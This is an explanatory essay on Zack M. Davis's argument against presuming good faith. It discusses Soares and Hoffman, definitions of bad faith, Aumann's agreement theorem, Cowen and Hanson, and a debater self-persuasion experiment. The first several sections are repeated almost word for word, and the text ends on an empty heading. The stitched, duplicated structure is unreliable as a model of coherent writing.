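# "Assume Bad Faith": Zack M. Davis's case against presuming good faith in argument

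## The norm Davis opposes and what he means by "bad faith"

*Assume Bad Faith* is a short essay about honesty in argument that Zack M. Davis published in August 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site mostly about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Davis argues that hidden motives are an ordinary part of human dealings, so people who tell each other to "assume good faith" are mistaken about how people argue. He also thinks "you are in bad faith" is a poor accusation, because it would fit nearly everyone. He recommends either leaving motives out of a discussion or naming the particular motive one suspects, which is milder advice than the title suggests.

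LessWrong's members vote each year on which older posts have held up. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted on the posts of 2023, and Davis's essay came 114th of 214 finalists (numbered 113 because the list starts from zero). The site features only the top 50. This was a middling rank among finalists, but members wrote 6,264 posts that year, and under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review* a post needed positive votes and at least one written review to reach the ballot. One reviewer thought the essay "quite good" and warned people who had skipped it because of its title and author that they probably had the wrong idea of its contents. Another called the title misleading and "sort of clickbaity".

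### The norm and its best defence

Wikipedia has a guideline called "Assume good faith" for its editors, who have to settle disputes with strangers. Editors also cite it against each other when they get angry. *Assume the assumption of good faith*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, urges editors to think hard before citing the guideline, since a person who seems to be assuming bad faith may not be.

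Davis describes a less formal version of the norm, which has two parts. People should presume that the other party is honest, but once they decide that someone is in bad faith, they should stop talking to that person and perhaps drive them out. The two parts fit together if bad faith is rare. Davis thinks it is common, partly because natural selection favours beliefs that benefited our ancestors, whether or not they were true, and partly because he takes lasting disagreement as a sign of hidden motives. If he is right, the second, harsher part is unworkable, because "applied consistently, there would be no one left".

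The best case for the mild half comes from Nate Soares, who in 2017 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Benjamin Hoffman quotes him at length in a reply, *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017). Soares argues that being able to expect good intentions from others in conversation is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a community whether or not they help maintain it. A critic who attacks someone's intentions therefore harms the whole community as well as the accused, which Soares calls "burning the commons". He allows that some people do mean ill and that stopping them is often worth the damage. But he suspects that young communities do this damage on false premises, because he thinks almost everyone in small, high-trust groups is almost always trying to do what they think is good.

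Soares accepts that good intentions do not guarantee good results and that a critic may still attack someone's judgement. He also grants that people with good intentions act on instincts that raise their status, influence or popularity, but he does not think this makes them worse allies.

This last concession is a problem for Davis. If his premise is that hidden motives are everywhere, Soares had accepted a good part of it six years earlier and still wanted people to presume good faith, though in a narrower sense. A commenter under *Assume Bad Faith* quotes another passage, from *Assuming Positive Intent*, in which Soares describes the ill-intentioned partner as someone explicitly set on embarrassing you in front of others, linking you to something distasteful in listeners' minds, or manipulating what you do. A person can defend a policy partly because it would improve their standing without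 doing any of these things.

Other defences appeal to the norm's effect on the person who follows it. One reviewer of Davis's essay wrote that people in conflict make too much of each other's mistakes and spiral into distrust, and that "assume good faith" is meant to interrupt the spiral. The reviewer added that this doesn't require a false belief, only keeping in mind that one may have misread the other person. *Doing principle-of-charity better*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that people mostly say "assume good faith" to stop others from assuming bad faith, which shuts discussion down. These defences would hold even if Davis were right about how common hidden motives are.

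### Hoffman's reply to Soares

Hoffman was at the time a persistent critic of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He begins by placing the burden of proof on Soares. If bad intent were as rare as Soares thinks, it would be odd for people to suspect it so quickly. Hoffman would expect people's social intuitions to be accurate, so he wants Soares to explain why this one would be wrong.

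A commenter argued that what people say and believe evolved for its effect on others as well as for its accuracy, and that an accusation of bad faith is an attractive weapon because it requires so little evidence. People's quickness to suspect bad faith would then be evidence that the accusation is useful, but not much evidence of how often it is true. The same commenter noted that Hoffman's closing claim, that nobody is intrinsically a bad person, also contradicts a strong and common intuition, and asked whether he had met the standard of evidence he was asking of others. Hoffman conceded that he had not ("Nope! Good point").

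Hoffman's main argument does not need the intuition. Soares contrasts a conscious wish to do harm with well-meant acts that turn out badly, and Hoffman thinks the interesting cases lie between them. For example, a firm might test versions of its advertising against each other and keep whichever draws the most customers, without asking why it works. Nobody at the firm has decided to lie, but nothing in the procedure favours true statements over false ones, and since most possible claims are false, the firm will end up making false claims. Hoffman describes the firm as following an incentive gradient that rewards distortion. He wants "bad intent" to cover this, so that intent becomes a pattern of behaviour an outsider can observe. He says the organisations he criticised often assured him that they had never held a secret meeting and resolved to lie. This did not answer his criticism, because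 he had not accused them of doing so.

He then argues for the reverse presumption. Honesty constrains what a person says, and we should assume by default that any given constraint is absent. Someone who claims to be honestly informing us is making a positive claim, which needs support, and a community that waits for unambiguous evidence before defending itself should expect more of what it failed to defend against. The advertising case seems to me much stronger than this step. Soares was writing about small, high-trust groups, whose members usually already have some evidence about each other.

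## The norm Davis opposes and what he means by "bad faith"

*Assume Bad Faith* is a short essay about honesty in argument that Zack M. Davis published in August 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site focused mostly on human reasoning and artificial intelligence. Davis argues that hidden motives are common in human dealings, and concludes that people who tell each other to "assume good faith" are mistaken about how arguments go. He also thinks "you are in bad faith" is a poor accusation, since it would fit nearly everyone. His advice is milder than the title suggests. He recommends either leaving motives out of a discussion or naming the particular motive one suspects.

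LessWrong's members vote each year on which older posts have held up. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 408 people voted on the posts of 2023, and Davis's essay came 114th of 214 finalists (numbered 113 because the list starts from zero). The site features only the top 50, but the finalists came from 6,264 posts written that year. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needed positive votes and at least one written review to reach the ballot. One reviewer thought the essay "quite good" and warned people who had skipped it because of its title and author that they probably had the wrong idea of its contents. Another called the title misleading and "sort of clickbaity".

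### The norm and its best defence

Wikipedia has a guideline called "Assume good faith" for its editors, who have to settle disputes with strangers. Editors also cite it against each other in heated disputes. *Assume the assumption of good faith*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, urges them to think hard before citing it, since a person who seems to be assuming bad faith may not be.

Davis also describes a less formal version of the norm. People should presume that the other party is honest, but once they decide that someone is in bad faith, they should stop talking to that person and perhaps drive them out. These two rules are compatible if bad faith is rare. Davis thinks it is common, partly because evolution favours beliefs that benefited our ancestors, whether or not they were true, and partly because he takes lasting disagreement as a sign of hidden motives. If he is right, the second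 rule is unworkable, because "applied consistently, there would be no one left".

The best case for the mild half comes from Nate Soares, who in 2017 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Benjamin Hoffman quotes him at length in his 2017 reply, *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*. Soares argues that being able to expect good intentions from the people one talks to is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone in a community whether or not they help to maintain it. A critic who attacks someone's intentions therefore harms the whole community as well as the accused, which Soares calls "burning the commons". He allows that some people do mean ill, and that stopping them is often worth the damage. But he suspects young communities of doing this damage on false premises, because in small, high-trust groups almost everyone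 is almost always trying to do what they think is good.

Soares acknowledges that good intentions do not guarantee good results, and he leaves critics free to attack someone's judgement. He also grants that people with good intentions act on instincts that raise their status, influence or popularity, but he does not think this makes them worse allies.

This last concession is a problem for Davis. If Davis's premise is that hidden motives are everywhere, Soares had accepted a good part of it six years earlier and still wanted the presumption. He wanted people to presume something narrower. A commenter on *Assume Bad Faith* quotes another passage, from the post *Assuming Positive Intent*, in which Soares describes the ill-intentioned partner as someone explicitly set on embarrassing you in front of others, tying you to something distasteful in listeners' minds, or manipulating what you do.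 A person who defends a policy partly because it would improve their standing need not be doing any of that.

Other defences appeal to the norm's effect on the person who follows it. One reviewer of Davis's essay wrote that people in conflict make too much of each other's mistakes and spiral into distrust, and that "assume good faith" is meant to interrupt the spiral. The reviewer added that this doesn't require a false belief, only remembering that one may have misread the other person. *Doing principle-of-charity better*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that people often say "assume good faith" mainly to stop others from shutting down discussion by assuming bad faith. These defences would hold even if Davis were right about how common hidden motives are.

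### Hoffman's reply to Soares

Hoffman was at the time a persistent critic of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He opens by arguing that if bad intent were as rare as Soares thinks, it would be odd for people to suspect it so quickly. He would expect social intuitions in particular to be accurate, so he puts the burden on Soares to explain why this one is wrong.

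A commenter suggested that people are quick to suspect bad faith because what they say and believe evolved for its effect on others as well as for its accuracy, and an accusation of bad faith is an attractive way to attack someone because it requires so little evidence. On this account, the quick suspicion is evidence that the accusation is useful, but not strong evidence that it is often true. The same commenter noted that Hoffman's own closing claim, that nobody is intrinsically a bad person, also contradicts a strong and common intuition, and asked whether he had met the standard of evidence he was asking of others. Hoffman replied, "Nope! Good point."

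Hoffman's main argument does not depend on the intuition. Soares contrasts a conscious wish to do harm with well-meant acts that turn out badly, and Hoffman thinks the interesting cases lie in between. A firm might, for example, test versions of its advertising against each other, keep whichever draws the most customers, and never ask why it works. Nobody at the firm has decided to lie, but the procedure does not favour true claims over false ones, and since most possible claims are false, the firm will end up making false ones. Hoffman describes this as following an incentive gradient that rewards distortion. He wants "bad intent" to cover it, so that intent becomes a pattern of behaviour that an outsider can observe. He says people often answered his criticism by assuring him that an organisation had never held a secret meeting and resolved to lie. He had no use for this assurance, because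 bad intent in his sense does not require such a meeting and he had not accused anyone of holding one.

Davis then reverses the presumption. He argues that honesty is a constraint on what a person says, and that our default hypothesis should be that any given constraint is absent. Calling someone honest is therefore a positive claim that needs support. He adds that a community that waits for unambiguous evidence before defending itself should expect more of the behaviour it failed to defend against. This step is weaker than the advertising case, because Soares was writing about small, high-trust groups, whose members usually have some evidence about each other already.

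The comments under Hoffman's post also lend Soares some support, because the problem he described seems to arise even when the accuser has the milder sense of "bad faith" in mind. Hoffman meant his charge mildly, as a way of pointing out distortions so that people could do better together. But he had recently used the language of confidence games and Ponzi schemes about effective altruist organisations, and one reader took it as strongly hostile, an attempt to discredit the target. Another said that such attacks made it harder to credit his more even-handed evaluations. Hoffman remarked that, as far as he knew, he was the only person anyone had accused of bad faith in the discussion of Soares's post.

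### Davis's definition and its critics

Davis uses Wikipedia's definition of bad faith, a sustained deception in which a person has, or pretends to have, one set of feelings while "acting as if influenced by another". He restates this as a mismatch between someone's apparent and real reasons for doing something.

Davis compares a soldier who waves a white flag and then fires when the enemy comes out of the trenches with a soldier in uniform who shoots without pretending to surrender. Both want to kill, and both may succeed. The first acts in bad faith, since the enemy leaves cover only because the flag is a recognised sign of surrender. Anyone who sees the other soldier's uniform knows what he is there to do, so he acts in good faith. A company's representative in a labour dispute also acts in bad faith by coming to the table, which suggests a willingness to compromise, with no intention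 of doing so. If the representative had announced at the start that the company would not move, there would be no bad faith.

The example of the two soldiers shows that hostility is not enough for bad faith, but it leaves open whether bad faith requires hostility. One commenter on the essay thinks it does. The commenter says that all of Wikipedia's cases combine deception with malice, and that the term is useful because it picks out this combination. Davis gives a better counterexample to this view in the comments. When he argues with ideologues on Twitter, he sometimes words things to sound more on their side than he is, because he fears they would otherwise stop listening. He calls this both bad faith and effective rhetoric. It involves no malice, but it is doubtful that most people would call it bad faith.

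*"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, a later LessWrong post, argues that bad faith requires knowing misrepresentation but not malice. In Wikipedia's examples, a negotiator has "no intent of compromising", a prosecutor argues a position "he knows to be false", and an insurer uses "deliberately misleading" language. Merriam-Webster's legal definition of good faith requires the absence of any intent to defraud. Its example of a landlord fits the post's definition less easily, because the tenant accuses him of bad faith only for promising to paint the apartment and never doing it. The post answers that one can accuse someone of something without being sure he did it.

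Ordinary usage supports the same conclusion. We speak of mistakes made in good faith, and of bargaining in good faith, where each side openly wants the better deal. Bargainers must pursue their aims honestly, but honesty need not be the aim itself. This is a strong objection to anyone who defines good faith as wanting to help others find the truth. It is a weaker objection to Davis's official definition, because bargainers don't hide their self-interest. But Davis departs from that definition when he discusses disagreements, where he describes good faith as both parties "just trying to get the right answer", which is a much higher standard.

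The narrow sense depends on what "intentional" means. A commenter on the later post describes a child who denies taking a cookie to stay out of trouble. Misleading the parent is only a means to that end, so if "intentional" requires that deception be the goal, almost no liar qualifies. A second commenter replies that knowingly saying something false is enough, whatever the purpose. That seems right, and it means the child's lie counts in the narrow sense. It leaves open how to classify people who avoid admitting to themselves that they know what they are saying is false.

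Davis conceded the point about usage. He told the author of the later post that he had understood the standard meaning all along and was making a "weird philosophical argument" that it rests on confusions about human psychology. He thinks much of what we usually call unintentional is intentional in a functionalist sense, which judges intent by what the behaviour accomplishes. He restates the idea in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* (January 2026), where he counts people as dishonest if they behave as if they had some goal other than the truth, even if they don't consciously lie. This is close to Hoffman's view of intent. Since Davis is proposing a change of meaning, citing a dictionary cannot refute him.

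One reviewer of the 2023 essay, however, pointed out a problem with changing the meaning of "bad faith". Davis says that believing bad faith is unusual gives people a warped view of the world, but it is unclear which sense of the term he means. If he means hidden motives, it is unclear that people think those are unusual, because that is not what they mean by "bad faith". If he means whatever they do mean, he has not said what that is, let alone shown that it is common. A second reviewer replied that Davis does define his term, and that his advice to say something more specific than "bad faith" is good even for people who use the phrase differently. This reply defends the advice but not the argument that other people are mistaken about how rare bad faith is, because that argument requires both sides to mean the same thing by the term.

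The word "apparent" also raises a question. One commenter worried that Davis would have to call it bad faith when two friends meet at a café and ask about each other's work, since the questions look like requests for information and the friends are mostly there for the company. Another replied that nothing is hidden, because both friends know this. The reply is a good one, but if a motive that everyone understands does not count as hidden, then a fair amount of everyday self-interest is not bad faith, and bad faith is less common than Davis suggests.

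### Presumptions and probabilities

In the exchange with Davis, the later post's author proposed treating "assume good faith" like the presumption of innocence, as a starting point that evidence can overturn. A court presumes innocence as a procedure, not as an estimate of how many defendants are innocent, and could do so even if most were guilty. Davis's claim that hidden motives are common counts against assuming good faith as an estimate of people's motives, but much less against assuming it as a procedure.

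Estimates should change with the evidence, and the standard account of how is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose we put the odds that a negotiator is only pretending to bargain at 1 to 4, and the negotiator then rejects every offer for a week. If a pretender is three times as likely to do that as a sincere bargainer, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. If both are equally likely to do it, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

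## Whether lasting disagreement reveals hidden motives

In *Assume Bad Faith*, Davis's argument from lasting disagreement to hidden motives runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolved social animals can gain from beliefs that persuade others to benefit them, even false ones.
2. When two people both want only the right answer to a factual question, they agree quickly.
3. Most of the disagreements people care about do not end quickly.
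4. So in most of those disagreements, something besides truth-seeking is at work.

The conclusion follows from the two claims about speed alone. Davis needs the appeal to evolution only to identify the "something", which could be a mistake or a blind spot rather than a motive.

### Why honest people should converge

In Davis's simplest case, one friend remembers that a concert is on Thursday, the other has just checked the website and says Friday, and the first changes their mind at once. Neither has any reason to lie or to prefer Thursday. Davis thinks quick agreement seems rarer than it is because people hardly notice such exchanges as disagreements. But then the disagreements people do notice are not a representative sample, and some of them may have lasted because the question is hard.

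His second case deals with hard questions. Two equally skilled people work on a physics problem and get different answers. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they never make the same mistake. Their answers then differ 19 percent of the time: 9 percent because only the first solver is right, 9 percent because only the second is, and 1 percent because both are wrong. When the answers differ, each solver has a 0.09/0.19, or about 47 percent, chance of being right. Each should therefore drop from 90 percent confidence to 47 before seeing the other's working. Even if both were right 99 percent of the time, each should still drop to just under 50 percent.

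A commenter on the essay objected that an advocate of one interpretation of quantum mechanics will not win over an advocate of another in an afternoon, because there is too much evidence to sift. The physics case partly answers this objection. Long before the two solvers find the answer, they agree that either of them could be wrong, and rival physicists could do the same.

The case does depend on how the solvers see each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) has a similar example, in which Janice and Danny know that when their maths answers have differed, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong the other 20 percent. Danny should therefore consider her answer as likely to be right as his own. The article contrasts this with someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is equally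 likely to judge the matter correctly. This person expects Taylor to agree, and would be 95 percent sure that Taylor was wrong if they disagreed. People often see their opponents in politics or religion this way, and they may be sincere.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if three conditions hold. First, they start from a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private evidence. Second, they both update ideally, by Bayes' rule. Third, their present probabilities for the claim are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

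Suppose Ann and Bob both start at even odds on some claim. Ann finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and Bob independently finds evidence with a ratio of 1/2, so Ann says 80 percent and Bob says 33 percent. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out the strength of the other's evidence from the stated number. Both multiply 4 by 1/2, get odds of 2 to 1, and settle on 67 percent.

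In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) explain the general proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who estimate the age of a car that sped away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John says five years and Mary says three. If John knew only this, he would still say five, because that is his estimate in every situation where it is true. Mary would still say three for the same reason. But they would then have the same information, and with a common prior they would have to make the same estimate. So their differing estimates cannot be common knowledge.

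Ideal reasoners also differ from real ones in how their conversations go. Hanson's *Disagreement is unpredictable* (2002) proved that people with common priors cannot publicly predict even the direction in which another person will disagree with them. In an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. Most of us would expect Bob to move to 10 or 15 percent. But if they were ideal reasoners with a common prior, Alice should expect his next estimate to be, on average, 90 percent.

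Aaronson proved that two ideal reasoners can come close to agreement in few messages, though he had initially suspected that honest people fail to agree because agreement takes too long. If the two take turns stating their current probabilities, they come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to come within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75 percent, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with a probability of 90 percent. The proof tracks the average square of their estimates, which cannot exceed 1. While the two are still too far apart, each message raises this average by more than δε², so they must come close enough within 1/(δε²) messages.

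### Cowen and Hanson on dishonest disagreement

Nineteen years before Davis, Cowen and Hanson reached a conclusion close to his. They considered whether people lie about their opinions, and rejected this because most people have a strong impression that they believe what they say. They then checked which of Aumann's assumptions his result needs. Small doubts about each other's honesty make only a small difference. The result also holds if people have many biases, as long as they have a "rational core" that treats its own hunches as data and corrects for them. But it needs common priors, so Cowen and Hanson asked what kind of priors people have.

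Cowen and Hanson suspect that each person starts out believing, without much evidence, that he reasons better than others. They cite a survey in which 94 percent of professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Combined with chance first impressions, such a belief could produce an endless supply of disagreements. Theorists dispute whether the belief is irrational, so Cowen and Hanson ask instead whether people accept such beliefs in others, and they find that people constantly complain about them. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people violate standards of rationality that they profess and hold others to, and they tentatively conclude that most disagreements are dishonest in this sense.

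This is a charge of hypocrisy, and a person could be a hypocrite without any hidden aim. Cowen and Hanson also argue that people are not fundamentally truth-seekers. They note that self-confidence can be useful, and that academics who accept the theory of disagreement still disagree, even with each other.

Cowen and Hanson also try to estimate the possible number of honest truth-seekers who understand the theory and live by it. If a fraction *f* of *N* people qualify, and each person has *C* long conversations, about *f*²*CN*/2 pairs should have stopped disagreeing, except over such things as values. If one in ten thousand of two billion people qualify, and each person has a hundred long conversations, that makes 1,000 pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some relationships that resemble those between fans or cult members and their leaders. They admit the calculation is crude.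 It is also weak evidence, since two economists could easily fail to hear of 1,000 pairs among two billion people.

### An experiment with debaters

There is better evidence that people come to believe what they want others to believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports experiments with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The competitions randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, and again after an hour of argument, the debaters estimated how likely it was that factual statements helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that over 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.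 Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After the preparation time, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that favoured it as about 7 percentage points more probable than their opponents did. After the debate, the gap was still about 5 points. Debaters also became more confident that their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect.

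Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion gave about 4.6 percentage points more probability to facts that favoured it. Afterwards, the difference was only about 1.4 points. These estimates are imprecise, but they fit Davis's argument. Many debaters had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics, and hearing both sides seems to have narrowed the political gap while leaving most of the gap between the assigned sides. Debaters who happened to believe in their assigned side also scored higher, so debaters had something to gain from believing it.

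The effect was only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, though. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side and partly failed to allow for this when forming their beliefs, which may explain much of the bias. Wanting to persuade started this process, but a debater could go through it without trying to fool anyone.

### The Dark World and the grey objects

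Davis wrote *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* as a reply to Duncan Sabien's essay *Truth or Dare*. Sabien had argued that expectations about other people can be self-fulfilling. People who expect exploitation put up defences that bring out the worst in others, and so end up among exploiters in what Sabien calls the Dark World, while people who expect kindness tend to receive it. Sabien wrote that Davis "does not understand how high-trust, high-cooperation dynamics work" and that readers should therefore not trust Davis's advice on good discussion.

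Davis grants that such expectations sometimes matter when people exchange favours. Housemates who share the chores have partly conflicting interests, so each must rely on the others to do their part. He denies that the same holds for finding out what is true. Suppose two people at a bus stop have seen different schedules, one listing the next bus in six minutes and the other in twenty. Both should conclude that one schedule is out of date and that the bus will most likely come at one of those two times. Each treats the other's report as evidence, as they would a barometer reading, and neither is doing the other a favour.

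Davis fears that people who treat a factual dispute like a quarrel between housemates will trade concessions. In his model, Jade and Ruby look at a series of grey objects. Jade mistakes 20 percent of them for green, and Ruby mistakes 20 percent for red. If each gives in whenever the other insists, they will agree that 20 percent are green and 20 percent are red, and each will be wrong about 40 percent of the objects instead of 20. They would do better to keep their own views and check the objects against a colour chart.

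The model is a good warning against splitting the difference, and it shows that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Even for ideal reasoners, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) leaves open the question of when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct. But the result depends on which claims Jade and Ruby accept from each other. If Jade trusted Ruby whenever Ruby said that an object was not green, and Ruby trusted Jade about red, they would get every object right. Davis has them trust each other only on the colour each is biased towards, because that is the colour each will insist on. Sabien does not recommend this kind of trust, and has written elsewhere that people who disagree should both try to see more of the truth rather than move towards each other. Davis accepts this advice but says it gives him nothing he can act on.

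The model also shows how little Davis's own conclusion has to do with motives. He judges honesty by behaviour, so he counts the quarrel between Jade and Ruby as dishonest, though neither is trying to mislead anyone. He says the same reasoning applies to a mislabelled barometer. Almost any stubborn error then counts as dishonest, which makes his conclusion easier to defend. But a barometer has no agenda, and Jade may not have one either, yet the 2023 essay ends with the claim that "there's always an angle". Lasting disagreement suggests, at most, that someone is failing to respond properly to the evidence. To show that a motive is responsible, Davis needs separate evidence, such as the debating experiment.

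### Honest ways to keep disagreeing

Even that weaker conclusion depends on the premise that honest people agree quickly, which most of the objections challenge. One objection is that ideal updating takes too much computation. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners. He estimated that bringing two of them within 50 percentage points of each other half the time would take more than 2 to the power of 36,864 basic operations, a number over eleven thousand digits long, though he expected later work to reduce it. People also tend to exchange conclusions instead of probabilities, which can be slow. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when two parties tell each other only which action they think best, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many messages, even in problems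 that need little communication in principle.

Davis's argument mostly survives this objection, because limited computation doesn't explain why people side with themselves, even though it explains why they don't reach exact agreement. In the physics case, a little arithmetic shows that one's own answer deserves no special weight. Hanson (2003) makes the point more generally in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* He considers people with a common prior who cannot do all the calculations but whose estimates pass some easy consistency checks. They can knowingly disagree about the world only if they also disagree about how large their errors are on average, and private information about the world doesn't help them settle that.

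A commenter on the 2026 essay said that people they respect keep disagreeing for more everyday reasons, either because sharing all the evidence would take too long or because some of it is secret. Aumann's theorem does not require people to share their evidence. Ann could work out how strong Bob's evidence was from his 33 percent, but only because she took it to be an honest and competent estimate. If she has no good reason to think so and cannot inspect the evidence, she may reasonably discount what he says. So the argument holds against this objection only where people have good reason to trust each other's estimates.

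Lasting disagreement need not reveal hidden motives, because people can start from different priors. Suppose Ann starts at even odds and Bob at odds of 1 to 4. They could share everything they know, agree that their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, and still end up at 67 and 33 percent, with neither hiding anything. One reviewer of *Assume Bad Faith* thought that a "non-trivial portion" of disagreements come from different priors. Aaronson writes that before doing his research, one of the two explanations he would have offered for lasting disagreement was that at least one party must be dishonest, irrational or indifferent to truth, which is close to Davis's view. He came to think this too misanthropic, and now attributes lasting disagreement to people not sharing a common prior. His example is five-year-olds at Sunday school, who he says are to some extent being given their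 priors there rather than updating a shared prior over possible religions.

Cowen and Hanson answer in part that human DNA has too little room to store a separate opinion on everything people will ever dispute, and that a person who got a prior by accident has little reason to prefer it to someone else's. This is a good reason to hold one's starting assumptions more loosely, but it does not show that people who fail to do so have a hidden motive. Davis's own review of his essay makes the more modest claim that "a lot of" apparent disagreements are disguised conflicts. That may well be true, but he cannot tell how many are disguised conflicts from the fact that disagreements last.

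The argument also fails when honest people wrongly distrust each other. Suppose each solver of the physics problem thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other would have contradicted them whatever the calculation showed. A different answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.1, so each solver's odds of being right fall only from 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1, or 83 percent. Both are honest, and both remain confident in incompatible answers. If they also believe Davis's argument, each will take the other's persistence as a sign of a hidden motive, trust the other even less, and so have more reason to persist. This is the kind of self-fulfilling suspicion that Sabien described, arising in a purely factual dispute, where Davis thought Sabien's lesson did not apply.

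## Bias, deception and two ways to argue without presuming honesty

Davis's broad sense of "bad faith" covers both liars and people who sincerely believe something false. In *Assume Bad Faith* he defends this by arguing that a listener who only wants to know what to believe can usually ignore the difference. Suppose an apple is green and someone tells you it is red. If you believe them, you end up with the same false belief whether they were lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses. In both cases, the colour they report does not depend on the apple's actual colour, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change your odds.

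Davis had taken a similar approach in *Algorithms of Deception!* (2019), where the speaker and listener are computer programs called Reporter and Audience. Reporter receives random numbers and outputs reports about them, which Audience turns into probabilities. The number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 3/16 and 4 with probability 1/16. As an invented example, suppose Reporter leaves out every 4 and Audience calculates probabilities from the remaining reports alone. Audience will then give 4 a probability of zero, and 1 a probability of 53 percent instead of 50. Audience's probabilities are predictably wrong even though every report is true and a program this simple has no intentions.

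Most real reports depend on the facts at least a little. In another invented example, a speaker always calls a product safe when it is safe, and calls it safe 80 percent of the time when it is not. If a listener starts at even odds and hears the speaker say "safe", the likelihood ratio of 1/0.8 raises the odds to 1.25 to 1, or about a 56 percent probability that the product is safe. The listener doesn't need to know whether the speaker is a liar or a sincere enthusiast, because the same percentages describe both.

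But the percentages often differ. A commenter on the essay gave the example of someone who says they have eaten calamari. A biased person is unlikely to be wrong about that, but a liar might make it up, so the claim deserves more belief from the biased person. When Davis shared *Assume Bad Faith* on another forum, a reader objected that a dishonest grocer could sell him a Granny Smith at the price of a Honeycrisp. Davis had explicitly set aside the question of whom to punish, but the example also counts against his claim about information. A colour-blind grocer would presumably make mistakes in both directions, while a cheat would pass off the cheaper apple as the dearer one. Davis's claim holds up better for self-serving bias, which can distort reports in the same direction as a lie.

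### What happens when the listener answers back

Suppose the listener presents a rebuttal. If the product is safe, neither kind of speaker retracts. If it is unsafe, the biased speaker retracts 60 percent of the time and the liar 10 percent. When a biased speaker holds firm, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the listener's probability that the product is safe rises from 56 to 76 percent. When a liar holds firm, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 58 percent.

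The difference also affects whether the rebuttal is worth making. After hearing "safe", the listener still thinks there is a 44 percent chance the product is unsafe. The chance of getting a retraction is therefore about 27 percent from the biased speaker and 4 percent from the liar.

Davis concedes that a biased person will often give in to a good enough counterargument, whereas a liar will keep lying until caught in front of an audience with power over them. A commenter replied that people use the distinction for exactly this purpose, to decide whether to make their argument or walk away. Another said that a speaker's sincerity hardly matters in a recorded talk but matters a great deal in a conversation. These replies seem right. Davis calls the difference between bias and deception "uninteresting" for modelling how information passes between people, but the exception he allows covers most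 arguments in which anyone would think of accusing the other side of bad faith.

### Sticking to the object level, or asking about motives

Davis offers two strategies for people who can't rely on each other's honesty. One is to stick to the object level, judging the arguments on their merits and treating the speaker's intentions as off-topic. He thinks this has most of the benefits of assuming good faith without presuming that the speaker is honest.

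The other way is what he calls full-contact psychoanalysis, in which people debate the arguments and also freely question each other's motives. Done well, he says, it resembles a negotiation. The two sides separate their real disagreements from their conflicts of interest, then look for changes that would benefit at least one side without harming the other. He thinks this is hard, and that most people should stick to the arguments themselves most of the time.

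Accusing someone of "bad faith" is not much use in either strategy. In an argument that stays at the object level, the other person's motives are irrelevant. In full-contact psychoanalysis, the accusation is too vague, because the accused can only protest their good faith. Davis would rather the accuser propose a specific motive, so that the accused can argue that their real aim is different.

He also suggests combining the strategies by starting at the object level and bringing up motives only as a last resort against stonewalling. Suppose you point out that someone has contradicted themselves, and they answer, "Look over there, a distraction!" At the object level, you can say you don't see how the distraction helps resolve the contradiction. To raise motives, you can say you think they brought it up to avoid addressing the contradiction. They must then either address it or give another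 reason for mentioning the distraction.

One commenter defended the vague accusation as a starting point. People constantly say things like "you're confused" and explain only if the other person needs it, and an accusation of bad faith can work the same way. But another commenter found that even politely suggesting bad faith usually makes a conversation much more hostile, so the explanation may never come. A specific accusation can also offend, but it at least gives the accused something to answer.

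### The factory and the wetlands

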